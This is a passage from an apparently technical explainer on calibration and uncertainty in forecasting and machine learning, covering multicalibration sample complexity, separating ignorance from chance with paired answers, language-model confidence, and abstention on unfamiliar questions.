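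Every correction in this proof makes the forecasts more accurate, so multicalibration doesn't require giving up accuracy, apart from a small loss when the algorithm rounds its forecasts at the end. In the opening example, replacing 80% by 95% for history and 65% for law lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375. The calibration score was already zero, so the whole gain is in refinement. Relabelling alone couldn't have achieved this gain, which depends on knowing each question's subject.

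### How much data it takes

A multicalibration algorithm needs enough past answers to measure each gap. Each correction depends on those answers and changes which sets the algorithm examines next, so if it keeps reusing the same answers, it may end up correcting chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with techniques from differential privacy, which stop the corrections from depending too closely on any single answer.

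*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) was the first paper to determine, up to logarithmic factors, how much data the task requires. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, so its numbers are useful only for comparison. The error ε is the average calibration error in the worst group, multiplied by that group's share of the questions.

| Task | Samples for error ε | For ε = 0.01 |
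| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary calibration, or a fixed number of groups | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | 1/ε³ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration by the original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 100 trillion |

Ordinary calibration takes few samples because the forecaster can state the overall average, which is a single number to estimate. A fixed number of groups increases the samples needed by only a constant factor. Three groups, for example, divide the questions into at most eight combinations, and the forecaster can estimate the average in each one. The higher rate appears when the list of groups grows as ε shrinks, even very slowly. The paper's hard case has roughly 1/ε kinds of question, whose chances rise in steps from one kind to the next. With a short, carefully chosen list of groups, the forecaster has to estimate almost all of these chances. Estimating one chance to within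 ε takes about 1/ε² samples, so estimating 1/ε of them takes about 1/ε³.

Multiplying by the group's share makes the guarantee weak for small groups. If ε is 0.01, the average gap can be as large as 10 percentage points in a group with 10% of the questions, and it can be any size in a group with 1%. A user who cares about a rare kind of question needs a much smaller ε.

Long lists cost surprisingly little data. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give an algorithm that needs about

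$$\frac{1/\varepsilon+\log(\text{number of groups})}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. At ε = 0.01, going from a thousand groups to a million raises this by only about 6%. Asking for more than a probability is more expensive. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, show that calibrating k linked quantities takes about 1/ε^(k+2) samples for k of 2 or more, so a forecaster that states both a mean and a variance needs 1/ε⁴.

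### Doing without randomness

Earlier algorithms that reached the 1/ε³ rate produced randomized forecasts, so two identical patients could get different risk scores. The best deterministic algorithms needed about 1/ε⁶ samples. In June 2026, Noarov and Roth showed that a deterministic forecaster can be multicalibrated with no more data than a randomized one, up to logarithmic factors, if the data come from a fixed distribution. The fixed distribution matters because an adversary can always prevent a deterministic forecaster from being calibrated by the ordinary measure of calibration error.

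Making each random draw once and keeping the result removes the randomness but can ruin calibration. Noarov and Roth show this with two questions that come up equally often. The system always gets the first wrong and the second right. On the first question the forecast is 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3, and on the second question these probabilities are swapped. A third of the forecasts of 1/3 then belong to the second question, so a third of them go with correct answers. Likewise, two thirds of the forecasts of 2/3 go with correct answers, so the forecasts are calibrated. But if each question gets one of the two values permanently, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

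Fixing the draws does little harm when every question is rare, because the effects average out, and the forecaster can learn a common question's chance from the record. At the best possible sample size, a wide range of question frequencies lies between these two cases. For ε = 0.01, questions that make up between roughly one in a million and one in a hundred of the total are too common for the first approach and too rare for the second.

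Noarov and Roth cover this range by giving each question an interval for its true chance, and the interval narrows as the question appears more often in the record. They then build a randomized forecaster that can only choose values in or near the interval, and fix its random draws. Forecasts for more common questions can vary less, so a fixed draw can do less damage there.

They also show that omniprediction, the guarantee for users with different losses, can require less data than multicalibration. Multicalibration on a suitable list of groups implies omniprediction, but a deterministic forecaster can achieve omniprediction directly from about 1/ε² samples, times a factor for the complexity of the losses and of the rival forecasters it has to match.

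### Finding the violations

The original algorithm checks every group on its list, which is impossible when the list is very long. With 1,000 yes-or-no features to choose from, there are more than 600 billion groups defined by exactly four features. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that finding a group with a large gap is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, in which a program must find a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance when no available rule predicts them well. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is no general shortcut, and the time this takes can grow as some power of the number of groups.

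Many classes of groups have enough structure for a fast search. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) assumes a search program that takes a set of weighted questions and returns the group that fits the weights best. An algorithm can then reach the 1/ε³ rate without listing the groups, but it needs d/ε³ samples, where d (the VC dimension) measures how complex the class of groups is. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about a hundred times as many samples as an algorithm that could list the groups would need. Okoroafor proves that, over a wide range of d, any algorithm that can access the groups only through such a program needs these extra samples.

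Checking an existing forecaster can be harder than building a new one. The multicalibration error adds up the sizes of a group's gaps at all forecast values. Each gap can be positive or negative, so m forecast values give 2^m patterns of signs, and each pattern may have a different worst group. Okoroafor proves that for some classes of groups, even approximating a given forecaster's error is NP-hard, although learning a multicalibrated forecaster for the same groups is easy. A regulator could therefore find it easier to train a new forecaster than to measure how badly a company's existing one is calibrated.

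### Three groups that force the slower rate

Without groups, some forecaster can keep its calibration error slightly below order T^(2/3) over T forecasts against any adversary. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that no forecaster can guarantee an error below order T^(2/3) with groups, even when there are only three and each forecast belongs to exactly one. Known algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors, even with many groups.

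The adversary in the proof is helpful in one respect, since it tells the forecaster the true chance of rain each morning. Over a million days, suppose it cycles through the 51 chances 25%, 26% and so on up to 75%, using each about 20,000 times. A forecaster who repeats the announced chance has an error of about 53 at each value because of random variation, or about 2,700 in total. Under ordinary calibration it could cover up most of this error by saying 50% every day. The three groups are designed to catch this:

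- days when the forecast is at least 0.1 points above the announced chance;
- days when it is at least 0.1 points below;
- all other days, when the forecast is approximately honest.

On each day in the first group, the expected error is at least 0.001 in the same direction, so the errors within the group can't be expected to cancel. The same is true of the second group, but in the opposite direction. If the forecaster were dishonest on all million days, the sizes of the two groups' total expected errors would add up to at least 1,000, so the larger would be at least 500.

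On honest days, different announced chances never get the same forecast, because the chances are one point apart. An excess of rain at 30% therefore can't offset a shortage at 31%. If every day were honest, the random variation would still be about 2,700. Departures of less than 0.1 points a day could reduce it by at most 1,000.

The proof shows that the forecaster doesn't gain enough by being honest only while the random errors happen to be small. If the forecaster is honest on a fixed fraction of the days with a given chance, the expected error for that chance is still of the order of the square root of the number of those days. For general T, the adversary uses about T^(1/3) chances and a margin proportional to T^(−1/3), and the penalties for honesty and dishonesty both grow as T^(2/3).

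These groups depend on the forecast as well as the day. Similar groups could arise in practice if a system is given a second model's forecast and its users want it to be calibrated on the questions where it is more confident than the second model.

Requiring calibration within groups doesn't worsen the rate at which error grows if the number of groups is fixed and they don't depend on the forecast. Three groups divide the days into at most eight combinations, and the forecaster knows today's combination before it forecasts, so it can run a separate calibrated forecaster for each one. The error in any group is at most the sum of the errors in its combinations, so it grows at the same rate as before, up to a constant factor. For example, if a million days split evenly into eight combinations and each forecaster has an error of at most T^(2/3) over T days, the errors add up to at most 8 × 2,500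 = 20,000, compared with 10,000 for a single forecaster. The method fails for groups that depend on the forecast, because the forecaster would have to know its forecast before choosing which of the eight should make it.

This escape is unavailable when the list of groups grows with the number of forecasts, T. The same paper proves that about (log T)³ groups, none of which depend on the forecast, are enough to force an error of T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. Reaching an average error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε³ forecasts, which is also the number of samples needed when the distribution is fixed. An adversary thus makes almost no difference to the rate for multicalibration on a growing list, although it does make ordinary calibration harder.

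Real sequences are usually easier than the worst case, and *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that takes advantage of this. It starts with one wide bin of forecast values and splits a bin only after using it often enough for rounding to matter more than random variation. Its worst-case error over T days is still about T^(2/3). If there are no groups and the chance of rain changes only J − 1 times, the error is about √(JT). For a million days in ten stable periods, that is about 3,200 instead of 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

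### Group-wise confidence in language models

In many cases, a language model's confidence depends on the wrong things. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, tested nine models on 2,364 medical questions and on variants that mentioned the patient's sexual orientation or religion. These details distorted both the models' accuracy and their confidence in ways that an average over all patients would hide. For example, describing a patient as homosexual consistently lowered accuracy.

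Calibration also depends on how many correct answers a question has. A model asked to name a Nordic country might divide its probability equally among the five correct answers, so its answer would be right but have a probability of only 20%. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of correct answers rises, models become more accurate while their estimated confidence falls. Nearly all the calibration methods it tested failed on a mixture of question types. No single rule for adjusting the probabilities can fix this, because an answer given 20% may be almost certainly right on one question and probably wrong on another. The study's own method adds up the probabilities of several high-confidence answers.

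Multicalibration requires sorting questions into groups, but a question to a language model is just text, without the recorded facts that a bank could use to group its customers. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) creates groups in two ways. One clusters questions by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content), and the other has the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. With the second method, the guarantee applies to the questions that the model classes as medical, for example, which may differ slightly from the questions that are actually medical.

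*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) calibrates within groups of question-answer pairs, and notes that the value of the calibration guarantee to a user depends on how finely the groups divide the pairs. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (2025) applies multicalibration to models that write programs. It also summarizes *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, a broader comparison by Hansen, Devic and colleagues that covered tabular, image and language data and found benefits in many settings, especially for large vision and language models.

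*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) starts from an existing list of groups and studies which to add, with low squared error as a goal. The formula for a single correction gives a rough estimate of how much adding a group lowers this error. A group with 2% of the questions and a gap of 30 points lowers it by 0.0018, while a group with 10% of the questions and a gap of 15 points lowers it by 0.00225. Someone whose questions all fall in the smaller group would still prefer to add that group.

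The number of available questions limits how fine the groups can be. If 2,364 questions are spread evenly over ten separate groups and ten levels of confidence, each combination has about 24 answers. When the true accuracy is 80%, the accuracy measured from 24 answers is typically off by about 8 points, so several of the 100 combinations would show a gap of 15 points or more by chance alone. Reducing the typical error to 2 points takes 400 answers per combination, or 40,000 in all.

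## Telling ignorance apart from chance

The right probability of heads for a fair coin is 50%. It is also 50% for a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, if both kinds are equally common and nobody has looked at the coin. Looking at both sides of the trick coin would reveal how it will land, which isn't true of the fair coin. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the trick coin epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and the uncertainty about the fair coin aleatoric because it comes from chance.

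Whether a model's uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance affects what to do next. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that looks at an X-ray and gives a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. If the scan is ambiguous, a better model wouldn't help. But the model may be unable to distinguish two kinds of clear scan, in which case a radiologist could easily see whether the bone needs a cast.

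### One toss per coin

Suppose one very large box contains only fair coins, and another contains only trick coins, half of them two-headed and half two-tailed. Someone draws 1,000 coins from one of the boxes and tosses each coin once. Every sequence of results has probability 2^(−1000), whichever box the coins came from, so no analysis of the results can identify the box. A forecaster that says 50% every time is calibrated for both boxes. Calibration on single outcomes therefore can't show whether a forecast of 50% reflects chance or ignorance.

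Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the uncertainty that enough data would remove. The trick coins show that the kind of data matters. Tossing a million more coins from the box once each gives no information about whether the next coin has two heads, but tossing that coin once settles it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a similar example and proposes distinguishing between ignorance that more data from the same source would remove and ignorance that only data from another source can remove.

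### Forecasts about probabilities

A forecaster can express the difference with a second-order prediction, which is a probability distribution over the possible chances of heads. For the fair coin, all the weight is on 50%. For the trick coin, half is on 0% and half on 100%. If p is the chance of heads and p̄ is its average under the second-order prediction, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

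$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\text{average of }p(1-p)}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of }p}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

| Coin | Second-order prediction | Total | Chance | Ignorance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | 50% for certain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Trick | 0% or 100%, equally likely | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unknown bias | anything from 0% to 100%, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

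Several research groups have trained neural networks to output such distributions, using a loss that compares each distribution with a single observed outcome. One family of these methods is called evidential deep learning.

### Why single outcomes can't reward honesty

A natural loss is the squared error of a probability drawn at random from the reported distribution. If the outcome y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, this loss is on average

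$$(\bar p-y)^2+\text{variance of }p$$

Any spread in the system's report of the coin's chance of heads adds to the loss whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the system does best by reporting no spread. The best report is complete certainty that the chance is 70% after seven heads in ten tosses, and that it is 100% after one toss that lands heads.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that every convex loss averaged in this way, including the squared and logarithmic losses, has the same defect. They required only that the reported uncertainty shrink on average as the tosses accumulate and that the report converge to the true chance. A system that is certain from the first toss fails the first requirement.

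The usual fix is to add a penalty for departing from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues proved that the system still reports certainty if the penalty has too little weight, and never converges to the truth if it has too much. Their theorems don't rule out a range of weights in between that avoids both problems. But in their simulation of ten tosses of a fair coin, the weight largely determined how spread out the best report was. At a weight of 0.00001, the best report was a single point. At 0.1, it was about as spread out as a uniform distribution over a sixth of the possible range, and at 10 it covered nearly the whole range.

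A cleverer loss might seem to offer a way out. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) considered losses in general in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting the distribution R when the outcome is y. A forecaster whose own second-order belief has the average p̄ expects a loss of

$$\bar p\,L(R,\text{heads})+(1-\bar p)\,L(R,\text{tails})$$

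The belief enters this formula only through p̄. Someone holding a fair coin and someone holding a trick coin both have p̄ = 50%, so they expect the same loss from any given report. A loss is strictly proper if an honest report always has a lower expected loss than every other report. The "fair" report would then need a lower expected loss than the "trick" report for the person with the fair coin and a higher one for the person with the trick coin, which is impossible. Therefore, no finite loss that depends only on the report and one outcome can be strictly proper for second-order predictions.

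According to the theorems in the 2023 paper, under either of two sets of extra conditions, an honest report can't even be guaranteed to tie for best. One set requires the loss to be lower exactly when the report gives the observed outcome a higher average probability. The claim is too strong, because the Brier score of p̄ meets the conditions and an honest report always ties for best under it. But this score ignores the spread, so it gives no reason to report the spread truthfully.

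Earlier studies found that the ignorance evidential deep learning networks report doesn't vanish even with infinite data. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this result and concludes that the networks work better as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) finds that the amounts of ignorance the networks report are meaningful only relative to each other.

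### Two tosses per coin

Tossing each coin twice is enough to tell the boxes apart.

| Result of two tosses | Fair coins | Trick coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two heads | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Two tails | 25% | 50% |

A single mismatch rules out the trick coins. If the coins are fair, the chance that ten coins all give matching pairs is 1 in 1,024. For any box of coins, half the share of mismatched pairs estimates the average of p(1 − p), which is the part of the uncertainty that is due to chance. The impossibility argument no longer applies, because the expected loss on a pair depends on the average of p² as well as on p̄.

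Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use this to train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The model predicts the first answer, sees it, and then predicts the second. A student who knows the material gains nothing by peeking at a neighbour's paper, so the amount by which the peek changes the model's prediction measures its ignorance. For an answer y, the estimated variance is

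$$P(y)\times\left[P(y\text{ again, after seeing }y)-P(y)\right]$$

For the fair coin, seeing a head leaves the forecast at 50%, so the estimated variance is 0.5 × 0 = 0. For the trick coin, the forecast rises to 100%, so the estimated variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Johnson and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when its reported averages and variances are correct within each group of cases it treats alike. Chebyshev's inequality gives a range for the true chance. For example, among cases with an estimated variance of 0.0005, the true chance is within 10 percentage points of the forecast at least 95% of the time.

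Barber's theorem rules out such narrow ranges when each question has one recorded answer and no assumptions limit how the chances vary. Johnson and colleagues show that paired answers avoid this result for yes-or-no outcomes, even when the model is miscalibrated, if a separate set of pairs is available to correct its variance estimates.

They also tested the method on text, where a correct statement can have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase the answer. They trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number". When they asked about the 2,506th digit, which the model hadn't learned, it gave a probability of 0.22% to a statement that the digit is spelled S-E-V-E-N. After the model saw that same statement as a supposed expert answer, the probability rose to 2.4%. The first probability divided by the second is 0.09, close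 to the 10% chance that an unknown digit is a 7. For "That's an even number", the ratio was 0.53.

The paper defines a hallucination as an answer that the source of the training data would never give. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that are hallucinations is at most one minus the average ratio. This limit usually held in the experiment, but the model was not perfectly calibrated. A few malformed statements got ratios of 10,000 or more, although a ratio should never exceed 1.

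More than 50 people had labelled each image in the CIFAR-10H collection, so Johnson and colleagues could directly check each method's estimate of its own squared error. They compared this estimate with the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the shares of people choosing each label. In a harder version of the experiment, they added extra categories and scrambled the centre of each image.

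| Method | Version | Estimated error | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight separately trained networks | original | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Eight separately trained networks | harder | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best pair-trained model | original | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Best pair-trained model | harder | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks made nearly three times as much error on the harder version, but they disagreed with each other no more than on the easier one. Agreement between similar models is weak evidence that they are right, since they can all miss the same pattern.

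### More than two answers

Two tosses per coin determine only the average and variance of the coins' chances of landing heads. In one box, half the coins land heads 25% of the time and half land heads 75% of the time. In another, three quarters of the coins are fair, and the rest are trick coins, half of which always land heads and half always tails. Both boxes give two heads 31.25% of the time and one head and one tail 37.5% of the time. Three tosses per coin don't distinguish the boxes either. With four tosses, 16.0% of the coins in the first box land heads every time, compared with 17.2% in the second.

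Ahdritz and colleagues call a system *higher-order calibrated* if each whole second-order prediction matches the actual spread of chances among the cases that receive it. With k independent answers to each yes-or-no question, a system can get within about 1/(2√k) of this ideal, or 5 percentage points for k = 100, plus any error in predicting the k answers. Splitting the uncertainty as in the formula above requires only two answers per question.

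They tested this by correcting an ordinary image classifier with the CIFAR-10H labels. The classifier's estimates of chance became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two brought a clear gain. When it attributed its uncertainty mostly to ignorance, the image was often closely cropped or showed an object from an odd angle, but people found it easy to identify. When it attributed its uncertainty mostly to chance, the image was usually of poor quality and people disagreed about what it showed.

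The guarantee applies to groups of cases. A doctor can learn from it that the model is grouping together clear scans of opposite kinds, but not which kind a particular patient's scan is. The guarantee also requires repeated answers for the same case, and a patient has only one medical outcome. Several doctors could each give an opinion, but this would measure how much doctors disagree, and they may all agree and be wrong.

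*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends the pair method to numerical predictions, for use in sciences where researchers can repeat a measurement. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies how quickly the error can shrink as the number of pairs grows, for predictors with a little added noise. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that even on CIFAR-10H, which has many labels per image, methods rank differently depending on whether the test is to estimate the reducible error on each image, to spot unfamiliar images, or to choose which images to label next.

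### What a prior can add

A Bayesian can separate ignorance from chance without repeated answers by starting with a prior opinion about which kinds of coin are likely. Bengs and colleagues conclude that second-order learning has to work this way. Their conclusion applies to data with one outcome per case, but methods that use pairs of answers need no prior.

In the two-box example, suppose one Bayesian thinks the boxes equally likely and another is 90% sure that the coins are fair. For the next coin, the variance of p is 0.125 for the first Bayesian and 0.025 for the second. Tossing a million coins once each changes neither variance, because the results are equally probable for either box, so the difference still comes entirely from the priors. But if ten coins are each tossed twice and each coin's two results match, even the second Bayesian becomes about 99% sure of trick coins.

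A prior can be reasonable, as when someone who has visited the mint expects fair coins. Most machine learning assumes that similar cases have similar chances, so that outcomes from neighbouring cases can substitute for repeated tosses. But the split between ignorance and chance is then only as reliable as the assumption. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the standard Bayesian guarantee requires the true pattern to be among those the model can represent, which is often impossible to check. Johnson and colleagues gave a Bayesian method a large sample from a pattern that varied faster in one region than the method's prior allowed, and it became confident of the wrong probabilities there. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that such errors consistently overstate chance and understate ignorance when a method does not account for its own bias.

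### Asking a language model the same question again

Sampling several answers from a language model is no substitute for tossing a coin twice, because the samples come from the model and not from the world. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 50% for a trick coin. Its guesses in two separate conversations will disagree half the time, just as tosses of a fair coin would. Given the question, the samples are independent draws from one distribution, so the pair test always gives an ignorance of zero. A model that wrongly gives heads a probability of 99% will repeat the same mistake almost every time.

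The model's weights and the question fix the distribution of its answers before anyone samples from it. More samples measure the spread of that distribution more precisely but add no new observations of the coin. Sampling can still be useful, because the spread is hard to read directly from the model and many wrong answers come on questions where the spread is wide. Letting the model reason can also bring out consequences of what it has already learned.

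Semantic entropy, a popular measure, groups sampled answers by meaning and computes how widely they are spread across the groups. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a correct one in only 58% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that has the same meaning in every sample. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that, with 15 samples per question, semantic entropy scored 88% on the same kind of comparison when the wrong answers varied and 46% when they were self-consistent. It also cites a student-run experiment in which OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its samples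 agreed, although the experiment did not record the exact model versions.

A wide spread can mislead too, since it may only mean that the question has several correct answers, as in the Nordic example. But *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a model given an ambiguous question may pick one interpretation and answer the same way each time, so its measured uncertainty stays low even though the user's meaning is unclear.

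## Abstaining on unfamiliar questions

A system trained only on lung scans from before 2019 has no examples of the effects of COVID-19. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show how new questions can differ from anything in a system's training data. The system might miss the new abnormalities while staying as confident as before. Abstaining would be safer, but the system has to recognize when to abstain and still answer the questions it can handle.

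### Two worlds with the same training data

Two possible worlds could have the same answers to every question like those in a system's training data, but opposite answers to every yes-or-no question of some new kind. The training data are the same in both worlds, so the system gives the same answers to 100 questions of the new kind, with the same confidence. Each answer is right in exactly one world, so the correct answers across both worlds total 100. If the system states 90% confidence each time, it needs 90 correct answers in each world to be calibrated in both. But in at least one world it gets at most 50 right, so its confidence there is at least 40 points too high. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because those data would also be the same in both worlds.

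A system could answer unfamiliar yes-or-no questions by coin toss and state 50% confidence each time. It would be roughly calibrated whatever the correct answers were, but its answers would be useless. A useful guarantee for unfamiliar questions must either assume some connection between them and familiar ones or let the system abstain. If it allows abstention, it must also limit it, because a system that abstained on every question would make no mistakes.

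### Recognizing an unfamiliar question

An AI system could try to detect unfamiliar questions and abstain on those. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a system can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. Their system must classify each input or flag it as unfamiliar. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's error rate approaches that of the best available rule at a speed guaranteed for every case under consideration.

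Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs makes this impossible. In the extreme case, both sources produce exactly the same inputs. The best rule then flags nothing if 10% of the test inputs come from the unfamiliar source and everything if 90% do, and it is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. A detector that has seen only familiar examples has no information about which case applies, so it flags the same share r of inputs in both. Its error rates are 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) and 0.1r + 0.9(1 − r), which add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Partial overlap also causes failure if one available rule is perfect on the familiar inputs and another is perfect on the unfamiliar ones.

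Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension makes ordinary classification learnable, but Fang and colleagues proved that it isn't enough for detection if some rule accepts infinitely many inputs as familiar and every input is flagged by at least one rule. Some boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs are then too complex for any rule in the class to match, and the best compromise again depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are. For standard neural networks, detection across all cases without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

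Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect when they are very different from familiar ones. If they always differ by at least some fixed distance, and all inputs lie in a closed and bounded region, comparing each input with its nearest training examples works given enough examples. Telling handwritten digits from photographs of objects resembles this case. Telling one collection of photographs from another is harder, and may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work everywhere.

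Their definition requires one speed of learning for all cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform definition. Under this weaker definition, a user knows that the detector will eventually work but may not know how many examples it needs.

### Never wrong, and rarely silent

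A system can also check whether what it has learned determines the answer, without first detecting whether the question is unfamiliar. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a strict version. The learner starts with a list of possible rules, one of which is true, and an adversary picks the questions. For each question, the learner either answers or outputs "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it is then shown the answer. One wrong answer fails the whole run, and the number of "I don't know" responses must stay below a fixed bound.

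One of their examples is a bar with an instigator, who starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a peacemaker is there to prevent it. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With three patrons, A, B and C, there are six possible pairs, written with the instigator first: AB, AC, BA, BC, CA and CB. The owner makes a prediction only when every pair not yet ruled out gives the same outcome.

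| Evening | Patrons present | Pairs that imply a fight | Prediction | Outcome | Pairs left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | AB, AC | don't know | no fight | BA, BC, CA, CB |
| 2 | A, B | BC | don't know | no fight | BA, CA, CB |
| 3 | A, C | CB | don't know | no fight | BA, CA |
| 4 | B, C | BA, CA | fight | fight | BA, CA |
| 5 | C | CA | don't know | fight | CA |

On the fourth evening the owner correctly predicts a fight without knowing whether B or C will start it. Every "I don't know" rules out at least one pair, so the owner can say it at most five times, whoever turns up. With 20 patrons the limit is 379. An owner who memorized the outcome for each group might have to say it more than a million times.

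The method can also learn probabilities. A learner can estimate a coin's chance of heads to within 5 percentage points, with a 5% risk of failure, by saying "I don't know" for the first 738 tosses and then announcing the observed frequency.

For other problems, the bound is too large to be useful. Li and colleagues mention rules of the form "yes if all of these features are present", where the learner doesn't know which of n features matter. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" about 2^(n/2) times. For example, a lock with 20 two-way switches has 40 features ("switch 1 is up", "switch 1 is down" and so on) and opens only when the right 20 are present. A learner that must never be wrong can't be sure that the next setting tried will fail, so it may say "I don't know" over a million times, while a learner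 that always predicts failure is wrong only once.

Requiring certainty causes this difficulty. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes "knows what it knows" learning as the case in which a wrong answer carries an infinite penalty, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 100%. The theorems below allow some mistakes, and most of them don't count every abstention.

### Arbitrary questions in a batch

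Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner see all the test questions, without their answers, before it decides which to answer. The test questions may come from any source, but the rule that determines the correct answers must be the same as in training and belong to a known class.

Suppose a drug works only at doses between two unknown limits, and none of the doses in the training data worked. The effective range must then lie within one of the gaps between training doses (or beyond the lowest or highest). If the learner always answers "no", an adversary can make every answer wrong by putting every test question inside the effective range. But a learner that sees the test questions can notice when many of them fall in the same gap. If it abstains in every gap with more than ten test questions and says "no" elsewhere, it makes at most ten mistakes.

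Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test questions.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining questions until no such rival exists.

The true rule fits the training data, so it is always a possible rival to the classifier. If the classifier still answered more than a share ε of the test questions wrongly, the true rule would qualify as a rival and the search would continue. When the search stops, the classifier therefore answers at most a share ε of the test questions wrongly. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test questions, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm also never rejects a training example. A rejected region that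 was built in so few rounds and contains no training examples is unlikely to contain many new questions from the same source as the training data, which limits abstentions on those questions.

With n training examples, n test questions and a class of VC dimension d, both kinds of error are about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the drug example, d is 2. With a million training examples and a million test questions, Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem guarantees, with 95% probability, an error rate of at most 3.1% on questions from the test source. The learner also abstains on at most 1.5% of questions from the training source. When training and test questions come from the same source, ordinary learning has an error rate of about d/n, so reaching 1% takes about 100 × d examples. With arbitrary test questions, reaching 1% takes about 10,000 × d examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues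 proved that for some classes no method can do much better.

The learner may have to abstain on many of the test questions. The share it abstains on is at most its abstention rate on the training source plus the statistical distance between the two sources, which is the smallest share of questions that would have to change to turn one source into the other. If the statistical distance is 30%, the drug learner abstains on at most 31.5% of test questions. If the sources have nothing in common, it could abstain on every test question under this bound.

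A similar limit holds when each abstention carries a fixed penalty. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that the total loss is at most the usual bound plus the penalty times the statistical distance. If the penalty is 0.2 and the distance is 30%, unfamiliar questions add at most 0.06 to the loss per question.

Rejectron relies on a program that can find the best-fitting rule even for noisy data, which is computationally hard for many classes of rules. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces it with a program that only has to handle noise in one direction, and proves that no weaker kind of program would be enough in general.

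### Questions slipped into a stream

A system that answers users one at a time can't inspect a batch of questions first. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a stream of questions in which some are clean, meaning drawn independently from a fixed source, and an adversary inserts the rest. The learner isn't told which are which, but it learns the true answer after each question. It is penalized for a mistake on any question, but for abstaining only on clean ones, so it can abstain on any number of inserted questions without hurting its score.

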